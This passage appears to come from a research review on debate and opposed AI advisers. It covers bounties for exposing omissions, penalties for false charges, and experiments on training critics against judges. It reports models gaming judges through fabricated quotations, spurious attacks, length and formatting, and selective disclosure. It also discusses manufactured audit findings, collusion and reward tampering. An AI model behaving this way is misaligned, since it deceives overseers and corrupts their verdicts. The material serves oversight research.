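If the second adviser already wants the change rejected, it will show the four failures without a bounty. The bounty matters when it would gain nothing by showing them, because its reward is the same whatever the overseer decides or depends only on the accuracy of its forecast.

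A bounty for exposing what a rival left out also matters when neither adviser is rewarded for the right decision. In the example of the faulty test machine, the overseer should postpone the decision, but one adviser is rewarded for approval and the other for rejection. Suppose each earns 1 if the overseer decides its way, 0.2 if the overseer decides the other way, and nothing if the overseer postpones. If the overseer is about to approve, the adviser for rejection would lose 0.2 by showing the machine's error log, so it keeps quiet. With a bounty of 1, it would gain 0.8 by showing the log.

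The bounty's effect depends on where it comes from. If the developer adds it from outside, the adviser for approval loses nothing by hiding the log, because it gets nothing whether its rival exposes the log or it shows the log itself. If the bounty is deducted from the exposed adviser's reward, exposure lowers that reward by 1, and hiding the log is better than showing it only if the chance of exposure is below 50%. An adviser who expects a competent rival would then show the log first, and nobody would collect the bounty.

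If the bounty for exposing an omission comes from outside, two advisers could also collude by taking turns leaving something out for the other to find, and both would gain. They would gain nothing from this if each bounty were taken from the adviser that left something out and given to the one that exposed it.

### Making false charges unprofitable

An adviser who earns a bounty for each omission it exposes has a reason to allege omissions that don't exist. Let b be the bounty, p the penalty for a spurious charge and q the probability that a check catches one. A spurious charge earns b with probability 1 − q and costs p with probability q, so its average payoff is

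(1 − q) × b − q × p.

False charges therefore stop paying only if

p > b × (1 − q) / q.

If the bounty is 1 and checks catch 60% of spurious charges, the penalty has to exceed about 0.67 to deter them. If checks catch only 10%, it has to exceed 9.

The penalty must be larger if a successful false charge also wins the adviser the verdict. If winning is worth v, then b + v replaces b in the formula. With b and v both at 1 and q still at 60%, the threshold doubles to about 1.33.

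A very large penalty isn't safe either, because a check can also wrongly reject an honest critic's charge. Suppose the checker dismisses 20% of *true* charges as spurious. With b = 1 and q = 0.6, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Penalty | Charge about a real omission | Spurious charge | How sure a critic must be before a charge pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Any charge pays |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 25% |
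| 3 | 0.2 | −1.4 | 88% |
| 5 | −0.2 | −2.6 | No charge pays |

With a penalty of 5, a critic who is certain that its rival has hidden something still does best by saying nothing. If the checker dismisses false charges more often than true ones, some penalty will deter false charges without deterring honest ones, but the range of penalties that work may be narrow.

One proposal for debate training, where critics have learned to attack correct answers, also uses a penalty of this kind. The critic would incur a large penalty whenever the other adviser could show that a critique was spurious. But the criticized adviser has every reason to call all critiques spurious, so its claim can't establish that one is.

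Rewarding a critic for exposing omissions is much easier when the evidence can be verified. If the critic must hand over the withheld log to make a charge, it can't invent the charge, and the checker only has to decide whether the log matters and whether the rival had it. That rule doesn't help when only the rival has the log. The critic can then say only that something seems to be missing, and somebody has to open the rival's files to find out.

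### What the critic has to see

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) uses an example from a collection of annotated AI answers to show how much a critic gains from seeing the source material. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them. An AI judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

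Kumar and colleagues then compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They scored each judge by averaging the share of faulty texts it flagged and the share of sound texts it left alone, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Even the worst judge with the source scored 18.8 points higher than the best judge without it.

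A critic without access to the relevant information may make answers worse. In a test of following instructions, an AI system revised its answers after complaints from a judge who couldn't see the instructions, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the system to revise without giving it any complaints, the share was 87%.

The critic may not need the whole source. Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors. But they selected the parts closest to the claims under review. That suits a search for false statements, but evidence the rival withheld may not be close to anything it said. Letting the rival choose the extract would be even worse, since it could leave out the same evidence again.

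Access doesn't guarantee that a critic will notice what is missing. Fox and colleagues cite results from *AbsenceBench*, in which models compared an original document with an edited copy. The models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at spotting insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% for deletions. *AbsenceBench* cautions that finding missing evidence or a missing step in an argument is a different and probably harder task than spotting simple deletions like these. A bounty might at least encourage the critic to use the slower checklist method that helped the judges of clinical notes.

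### Nitpicks and the overseer's time

Experience with AI code reviewers shows that it is hard to reward thoroughness without also rewarding nitpicks. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find faults in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and training rewarded the kind of critique they rated highly.

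CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Reviewers also preferred model-written critiques to human ones for 63% of naturally occurring errors. Critiques that raised more issues included more real bugs, but also more nitpicks and invented bugs. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

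McAleese and colleagues also ran their critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had already rated flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, people who saw the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second person rated such answers without a critique.

OpenAI later built a reviewer for everyday use, which can read a whole code repository and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted missing some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy reviewer. They judge a comment by

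P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The same formula can help decide which alleged omissions an overseer should hear about. Suppose that checking an allegation causes a loss of 2 and a false alarm adds a further loss of 1. If the missing evidence would prevent a loss of 10, the allegation is worth raising when it is at least 27% likely to be correct. If the evidence would prevent a loss of only 3, the allegation must be at least 75% likely to be correct. With the bounty and error rates in the earlier example, a penalty of about 1.04 would make a critic speak up at 27% confidence, and a penalty of about 2.33 would raise that threshold to 75%.

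More false alarms may be acceptable in training than in use. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks when they train models to write code, because no person has to read each false alarm. They put accuracy first for the reviewer that people see. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of that reviewer's comments, although some of the other comments may have been correct but not worth acting on.

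Critics can also make checking easier by saying exactly where to look. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and made the judge cite a sentence for every complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer.

### Costs of showing and of hiding

Advisers can be penalised for hiding evidence, as with a fine for exposed omissions, or for showing it, as with a penalty for long reports. Kartik and colleagues find that these two kinds of penalty have opposite effects when a second adviser may also speak, because an adviser expects any further evidence to move the overseer, on average, towards what the adviser already believes.

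Suppose an adviser wants a change approved but has evidence that puts the chance that it is sound at 45%. If the adviser stays silent, the overseer will put the chance at 50%. If the downside of hiding the evidence exactly cancels the benefit of those five extra points, the adviser is indifferent between hiding it and showing it. But when a rival may speak, the adviser expects the overseer's estimate to move from 50% towards 45% anyway. The benefit of hiding the evidence is then smaller than the downside, so the adviser shows it.

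Now suppose the evidence puts the chance at 60%, the overseer would put it at 50% if the adviser kept quiet, and showing the evidence is as bad for the adviser as a ten-point rise in the overseer's estimate is good. Without a rival, the adviser would be indifferent between showing the evidence and keeping quiet. With one, it expects the rival to move the overseer towards 60% anyway, so it would gain less than ten points by showing the evidence, and it keeps quiet.

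A penalty for hiding evidence therefore makes each adviser's openness encourage the other's, while a penalty for showing evidence makes each adviser's openness discourage the other's. The second effect can be strong enough that adding an adviser leaves the overseer worse off. In an example from Kartik and colleagues, each adviser has an 80% chance of holding evidence, and the overseer's loss is the squared error of an estimate. A single adviser shows both conclusive and favourable but inconclusive evidence, and the average loss is 0.1864. If a second adviser with the opposite bias joins, each shows only conclusive evidence and the loss rises to 0.19. The difference is small, and the penalty for showing evidence is very large in this example, at 0.36 on a scale where moving the overseer from certain disbelief to certain belief is worth 1. Still, a developer who adds a bounty should check that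 the rules don't also penalise advisers heavily for showing evidence.

These results assume that each adviser draws separate evidence about the truth, which two copies of a model working from the same files don't do. Kartik and colleagues also consider opposed advisers who each may or may not have seen the *same* piece of evidence. Even with no costs, each shows less than it would alone. When both are silent, the overseer can't tell whether one is hiding bad news or the other is hiding good news, so silence looks less suspicious. With a cost of hiding, a second adviser might make the first either more open or less. The case for a bounty with such advisers rests on its direct effect of rewarding whoever shows the evidence.

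### Critics paid for errors

Experiments have so far mostly rewarded AI critics for catching a rival's errors, not its omissions. The method closest to a bounty is reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested on short biographies and code in *RLAC* (2026).

For the biographies, one model writes the text and a critic names one claim in it that is probably wrong. An external checker compares that claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. Training then adjusts both models, so the critic has to keep up as the writer improves.

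When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, the critic's method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for the critic's method. On programming problems, the critic proposed test cases that the code might fail, and the trained models did slightly better on average than models trained with two rival methods.

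The critic's only penalty for a spurious charge was losing the reward. This fits the bounty formula, because the required penalty falls to zero as the chance of catching a spurious charge approaches 100%. It also makes the method depend on the checker. When Wu and colleagues replaced the checker's findings with random ones, the writer was slightly less accurate after training than before.

Another test shows what can go wrong when only errors earn a reward. Wu and colleagues stopped training the critic and trained a smaller writer, Qwen3-4B, against it.

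| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Critic that keeps learning | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

The writer trained against the frozen critic got the best accuracy score, partly by saying less. It dropped true facts along with false ones, and the critic's reward gave it no reason to object. The critic that kept learning avoided this result, but it was also rewarded only for finding errors. Such a critic would have no reason to challenge an adviser for leaving out a failed test, because the omission is not a false statement.

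### Language models in a disclosure game

The same shift from lying to leaving things out appears when language models play a disclosure game. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had one model describe to another a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. The sender knew 12 or 24 attributes and could state, misstate or omit each one. Only half of the attributes were checkable, and the receiver could check only a few of the sender's statements before estimating every attribute. Senders incurred a small penalty for each statement and a separate penalty if a check proved one false.

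The researchers then changed the rules for one pair of models, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing, the sender fabricated and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of anything the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped fabricating and instead revealed only the favourable attributes. Even so, the receiver's estimates were more accurate than under the other rules, so reliable checking helped overall.

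Receivers did little to correct for the gaps. In the games with 24 attributes, three of the five models tested assumed that missing values were about average, as if the sender's silence meant nothing. Silence wasn't always a sign of bad news, since each claim reduced the sender's payoff. A rival who could point to the missing attributes would have had plenty to report, but Mahmud and colleagues' game had only one sender, so it doesn't show whether a bounty would have worked.

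Training a critic for that job requires reports in which somebody knows what is missing. Fox and colleagues found no public collection of clinical notes in which a known fact was certainly absent, so they made their own. A developer could adapt the method behind CriticGPT by deleting decisive evidence from complete reports, instead of inserting bugs into code, and rewarding the critic for identifying what was deleted. The training set would also need intact reports, so that the critic learned not to claim omissions where there were none. But an adviser who gains from an omission may choose it more cleverly than the developer would, and may rewrite the rest of the report to hide the gap. The critic would therefore also need practice against advisers rewarded for keeping the evidence hidden.

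## What training on a judge's verdict has produced

When Wu and colleagues trained a critic, an external checker decided whether each of its charges was true. Most questions an overseer asks have no such checker, so the critic's reward has to depend on a judge who can be wrong. Training may then lead to *judge exploitation*, winning verdicts through the judge's weaknesses rather than through better answers or arguments. Zhou's model learned to do this without an opponent. An opponent might prevent it by pointing out the errors, or might learn to exploit the judge too.

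Experiments on training with a judge's verdict seem to contradict each other, partly because they measured different things. An opponent can improve the answers a model learns to give without making the judge's verdicts more accurate, and the opponent's arguments may be poor in either case.

### Debates about hidden stories

The first clear gain came from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). Two copies of Llama 3 8B read a short story and defended assigned answers to a question about it. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only their speeches and the passages they quoted. The researchers had trained it on earlier human verdicts because the ordinary version sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

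At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each one and recorded the judge's final confidence in that side. They then trained the model to prefer the speech that led to higher confidence. The training did not use the correct answers.

The model's win rate in debates against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained without an opponent also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

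The debaters learned to show more evidence, and their speeches contained 96% more quoted words after training. The consultants' speeches contained 70% fewer, although that drop was barely significant. The consultants may also have learned what worked on one particular judge. When Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge instead, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.98 with the first judge's for the debaters, but only 0.51 for the consultants.

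The disclosure theorems would lead a developer to hope for this result, since the evidence was verifiable and the rewards were opposed. But the debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two who never saw each other's arguments, and 77% after a debate. It was just as accurate in one-turn debates, where neither side could reply.

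### One model as solver and critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an experiment that used neither hidden evidence nor assigned answers. A solver answers a difficult competition mathematics problem, and a critic responds. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles with different instructions, and training adjusts its single set of parameters using the results from both. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed throughout training. It votes on whether the solver's final answer is right. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − r.

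The judge could solve only 66.7% of the test problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was often checking work it could not have done.

For comparison, the researchers also trained the solver without a critic, and with rewards from an answer key.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
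| Judge's verdict, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdict alone and training on the right answers. The two-point gain is small and is based on three training runs without a critic and four with one.

The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training. The solver's accuracy stayed close to the peak with a critic, but fell without one even as its reward kept rising.

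Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let TP and FN be the numbers of right answers that the judge approves and rejects, and let TN and FP be the numbers of wrong answers that it rejects and approves. The coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

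If 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 60 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.52. If the judge later approves 68 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls only from 80% to 73%, but the coefficient drops to 0.25. In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

The solver with no critic learned to win votes with text that had little to do with mathematics. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver that faced a critic did not learn these tactics, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

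### A critic that stopped conceding

Early in training, the critic often agreed that a solution was right. Its instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions, and included the line "Your primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost." But confirming a solution makes the judge more likely to approve it, which lowers the critic's reward. By late in training, the critic rarely agreed that a solution was right. In one run, the critic had instructions not to suggest that a solution was correct, and it also ended up rarely agreeing.

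Opposed rewards can produce opposed behaviour, even in a model instructed to be honest. The drawback is that the judge then learns nothing from the mere fact that the critic objects, because a critic trained this way would probably object even to a software change that had passed all ten of its tests.

The content of the objections could still help. Sometimes the critic pointed out steps the solver had skipped. At other times it quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex, which won it a few votes but rarely a majority.

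Kenton and colleagues discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so the quality of the critiques matters less to them than it would to many overseers. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer and accept that it may lie, provided the solver's answers improve. An overseer who wanted to read both advisers before deciding would need a better critic.

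### Limiting what the critic can write

The method worked only when the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs with no limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour length. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, prevented this.

Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them. The critic has an advantage because it can fit its attack to a solution it has already seen, while the solver has to prepare for any objection. Even with restrictions in place, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws.

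A word limit may also keep out good objections, since 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle error. If an adviser's job is to show what its rival withheld, the limit could force it to leave out evidence too. A developer might avoid this by letting advisers attach test logs that don't count towards the limit.

The researchers also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. A critic still improved the solver's training, and letting the solver reply improved it further, although a reply had made no difference with the normal judge. But the critic now relied mainly on bluffs, including invented quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. When the solver could reply, the judge went back to checking mathematical details, although the solver's replies were also full of emphatic formatting and accusations.

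### Instructions to mislead

In another experiment, the solver had instructions to give wrong answers. At first it did, and sometimes revealed this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, it ignored the instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver with normal instructions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. This change happened with or without a critic, so it came from the judge's reward rather than specifically from opposition.

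With the weakened judge, the critic was also told to argue for the wrong verdict. The solver's accuracy still rose about as much as before, but the critic went on inventing errors and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The judge believed the critic, so training did not discourage it from inventing errors.

Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a relatively mild test, since a model might be harder to correct if earlier training had made it deceptive. A change in behaviour does not establish what goal, if any, the model has learned. They also point out that debate works in theory only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and that models that were already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge.

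### Knowing the answer and getting it across

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main experiment, so the researchers tested whether the critic could do better. They used the answer key to train two versions of it on solutions from a fixed model. They rewarded the first for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded the second only if the *judge* reached the right verdict, and it improved slowly.

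The model could therefore learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but had trouble getting the judge to agree. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy for the critic to learn from. The second critic had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones, unlike the critic in the main experiment.

Here the judge could see the whole solution and its adviser had every incentive to lead it to the truth, but progress was still slow. This is a problem for any plan that relies on rewarding advisers correctly, because the disclosure theorems assume that the overseer decides correctly once all the evidence is available.

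### Better answers, worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who used a similar design with the model Qwen3-30B and an easier set of mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose in that study too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with harsh, spurious attacks, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

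The answers improved even though the verdicts got worse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, explains that the judge's accuracy doesn't have to rise, as long as its verdicts are informative on average. Suppose a fierce critic leads the judge to approve only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A right solution still receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training can favour right solutions. But an overseer who relied on these verdicts would reject four out of five right solutions.

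Something similar happened outside debate. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an AI auditor for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. When they instead used a reward that compared pairs of investigations, they also had to include harmless models among the targets to keep false alarms rare.

### Choosing the most damaging critique

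Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selection, without changing any model's parameters. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. To imitate a solver trained to win, the researchers calculated what would happen if they drew n solutions at random, allowing repeats, and kept the one with the highest score. If they rank the solutions from 1 to 50, with 50 the highest-scoring, the chance of keeping the solution with rank k is

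(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The highest-scoring solution has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten, so taking more draws simulates more training. Favouring the critiques that lower the solution's score the most can simulate a critic trained to win in the same way.

The main test used 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both solver and critic. When the researchers selected programming solutions by the judge's score alone, the judge approved more of them but fewer were right. Adding an ordinary critique counteracted this. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones barely changed accuracy in any subject. A reply from the solver raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

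Arcadia Alignment considers it unsettled whether a stronger critic helps, because its method could not detect small gains. In a follow-up comparison, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot. Using the same number of critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except on programming questions when the solver could reply.

One published example shows how a damaging critique can be wrong. A program used a faulty formula for the average number of random moves it takes to visit every point in a star-shaped network. Two critiques tested the formula on the same small network, a centre joined to two outer points, for which it gives 6. The first critique also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula happened to work in this case. The second calculated 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after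 the first critique and no chance after the second.

The true value is 5. The first move reaches one of the outer points. Each attempt to reach the other takes two moves and succeeds half the time, so reaching it takes four more moves on average. The second critique was right that the program was faulty, but it gave false evidence, which the judge accepted.

### A game in which little was learned

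Opposed rewards may also fail to produce an effective challenge to a dishonest adviser. In ordinary debate, such an adviser can split its argument into many steps and hide the flaw in one that nobody can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a game to prevent this. A *prover* breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an *estimator* gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one to break down further, ideally one where its own estimate differs greatly from the estimator's.

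Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this game on reading questions like those Arnesen and colleagues used, with Llama models of one, three and eight billion parameters. A stronger model checked the final claims, so neither player needed to persuade a judge. The quadratic scoring rule rewarded the estimator most for honest probabilities. The prover earned rewards for exposing poor estimates and reaching correct answers.

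Neither player improved much. In a published example, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5 even though it could read the story. A probability of 0.5 loses 0.25 on every claim, true or false. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and training hardly changed its behaviour in the experiment with the smallest model. Some of the prover's smaller claims had little connection with the claims they were supposed to support.

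Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't translate into something that models can learn, and that this isn't just a matter of scale. Their results are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion because they used small models, shallow debates and short training runs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always faces a nearly optimal opponent. Guan and Hou updated the estimator five times as often as the prover, but it still didn't become a good opponent.

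The experiment suggests that a model must already show a behaviour at least occasionally for training to strengthen it. If a prover almost never breaks a claim down sensibly, rewarding good breakdowns has little effect.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Advisers | Task | Source of the reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Hidden stories | GPT-4 Turbo, trained to judge | More accurate verdicts |
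| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Hard mathematics | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Better answers, stable verdicts |
| Wells and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Easier mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | Better answers, worse verdicts |
| Arcadia Alignment | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6, without training | Programming, puzzles, proofs | Weaker open models | A critic generally helped, a stronger one added little |
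| Guan and Hou | Llama, 1B to 8B | Stories | A stronger model that checked claims | Little learning |

Kenton et al. and Wells et al. both report that the solver's answers improved, but they disagree about what happened to the judge. The word limit is probably an important reason for this difference, since the critic also came to dominate in Kenton et al.'s early runs, which had no limit. The limit can't explain the whole difference, because the solver's accuracy collapsed in those runs, while Wells et al.'s solver kept improving.

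Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the easier set, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. If most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find and can win often only by attacking correct work. On harder problems, it can get more reward by looking for mistakes.

The judge's strength also matters. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge fell for bluffs that their normal judge mostly resisted, and Wells and colleagues' critic took longer to exploit the stronger of their two judges. But a strong judge may need a critic less. In tests without training, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The critic had the advantage of the last word in both mathematics experiments, so that doesn't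 explain why their results differed.

Results also differ on whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues report that critics which did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than no critic, while Arcadia Alignment got most of its gains from ordinary critiques. One possible reason for the difference is that Arcadia's critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was better to begin with.

Another possible reason is that Arcadia Alignment selected answers separately for each question, so its method could not find a trick that works on many questions, as training can. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their problems for training, the solver's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while each mathematical skill helps with only some of them. A fixed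 critic might therefore be enough at first but fail once the solver has learned what the critic tends to overlook. Training a solver for a long time against a strong, fixed critic would test this.

### Tasks without an answer key

All five experiments used tasks with checkable answers. Most did not use the answers in training, but the researchers needed them to find out whether the training had worked. Overseers most need advice on questions without checkable answers, such as whether a research plan is promising.

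Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on subjective questions than in mathematics. In a review of this research, Carro and colleagues describe debate training as promising but say preventing exploitation of the judge is an open challenge.

Researchers have begun to train models on questions without checkable answers, but generally without opposed advisers. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small model, Gemma-4 E4B, writes eight answers to each moral question, then judges all 28 pairs itself. It compares each pair in both orders, and a preference that changes with the order counts as a tie. This keeps an answer's position from deciding the preference, but the answers don't include criticism of each other. The paper's subtitle describes the resulting models as "decisive but pliable". Pairwise comparison doesn't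 prevent judge exploitation either. When Kenton and colleagues tried it on mathematics, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains critics to help another model revise its work. One reward is 1 if a judge thinks the revision is better than the original, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if the revision is worse. Another also depends on whether the critique identified a real weakness and whether the other model acted on it. The critic is rewarded when the judge likes the revision, so it has no incentive to object if the judge likes it for the wrong reasons.

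## Whether a model trained to win wants to win

By the end of training, Kenton and colleagues' critic behaved much like an adviser who preferred rejection. The disclosure theorems assume that an adviser's preference also determines what the adviser shows when the question, the judge or the options are new. An overseer facing an important decision will often be in a situation that training didn't cover.

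### Reward, behaviour and goal

A developer can directly record a model's training reward and behaviour, but not its *learned goal*, which is what the trained model's behaviour aims at. This goal may differ from what the training rewarded, and knowing it would help predict what the model will do in a new situation.

For example, a developer might train a critic of software changes by rewarding it whenever the judge rejects a change. If most of the changes have real faults, several goals could lead to much the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later.

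| What might explain the behaviour | The judge has already decided to reject, but the critic knows of another fault | The change is flawless | The critic could alter the record of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants a high reward | Says nothing more | Invents a fault | Alters the record |
| It wants the judge to reject | Says nothing more | Invents a fault | Leaves the record alone |
| It wants to find real faults | Reports the fault | Says it found none | Leaves the record alone |
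| It has a habit of criticising and no goal | Reports the fault | Objects anyway | Leaves the record alone |

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the standard account of this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Training searches for a model that scores well, and the model it finds may itself search for ways to achieve a goal, which need not be a high score. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot whose learned goal is to have dust inside its vacuum cleaner. The robot cleans the room well, but when it notices the soil in a potted plant, it vacuums that up too. The paper also warns that a model that understood its training might do what training rewards only to prevent training from changing its goal.

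### Six premises

The argument that zero-sum rewards give two models opposed preferences depends on all of the following premises, each of which is open to objection.

1. *The rewards are zero-sum in every case.* A penalty for long answers already breaks this if it isn't passed on to the rival.
2. *Training finds behaviour that earns close to the highest reward available.* Training can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, and Guan and Hou's players hardly improved at all.
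3. *The behaviour comes from a goal.* A collection of habits, such as checking the arithmetic and sounding confident, might win just as often.
4. *The goal is to win.* It could be anything that usually went together with winning in training, as the table shows.
5. *The models have no other goal that outweighs winning.* A language model has learned a great deal before debate training starts, and two copies have learned the same things.
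6. *The goal still governs what the models do after training.* Nothing rewards them for winning any more, and the situations may be new.

A developer can make the first premise true by writing the reward formula correctly. The other premises depend on what training does to the model, which the developer can influence but not fully control.

### What the reward does to the model

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against assuming that a model comes to want its reward. The essay is about policy-gradient training, a common family of methods that make a response more likely in proportion to how well it scored.

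The simplest version has a critic who holds a decisive fact and exposes it with probability p. If exposing earns an average reward of R₁ and silence earns R₀, one round of training changes the log-odds of exposing by an average of

η × p × (1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀),

where η sets the size of each training step. The formula makes a rewarded response more frequent, but it doesn't say why the model gives that response. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), Turner describes reward as a tool for controlling the strength of updates to the network.

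Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as a system that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is to get a pizza, it would rather have the reward and no pizza than the pizza and no reward. A model can get a lot of reward without meeting this definition. As of 2024, Turner knew of no case in which reinforcement learning had produced an artificial system that intentionally sought to maximise its reward.

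There are good reasons not to rule out that a model trained to win wants to win. Turner thinks the strongest is that human brains learn partly by reinforcement, and people often care about things closely tied to their brains' reward signals. Language models are also trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already produce reasoning about how to get it, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. The argument against this possibility also applies less clearly to systems that plan by searching through possible actions. Commenters on Turner's 2024 post disagreed about whether AlphaZero, a game-playing program that plans this way, aims at its reward or at something it learned to associate with reward.

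One of those commenters distinguished "optimized for", "optimizing for" and "optimal for", which are easy to confuse. In training, Kenton and colleagues optimized their critic for winning votes. That doesn't show that the critic was trying to win votes, and it probably wasn't optimal for winning them either, since its reward levelled off early.

Turner's argument weakens the case for opposed advisers less than it might seem to, because an overseer doesn't need an adviser that wants reward. An adviser that wants the judge to reject the change would meet the theorems' conditions, and it would be safer because it would have no reason to tamper with the record of the votes. Turner gives reasons to doubt the first row of the table, but the second row could still be true.

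### What debate assumes about its debaters

The theory in the original paper by Irving and colleagues assumes that each agent maximises its probability of winning. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a single debate would give no particular reason to believe the answer. Confidence in the answer is supposed to come from training the models to win.

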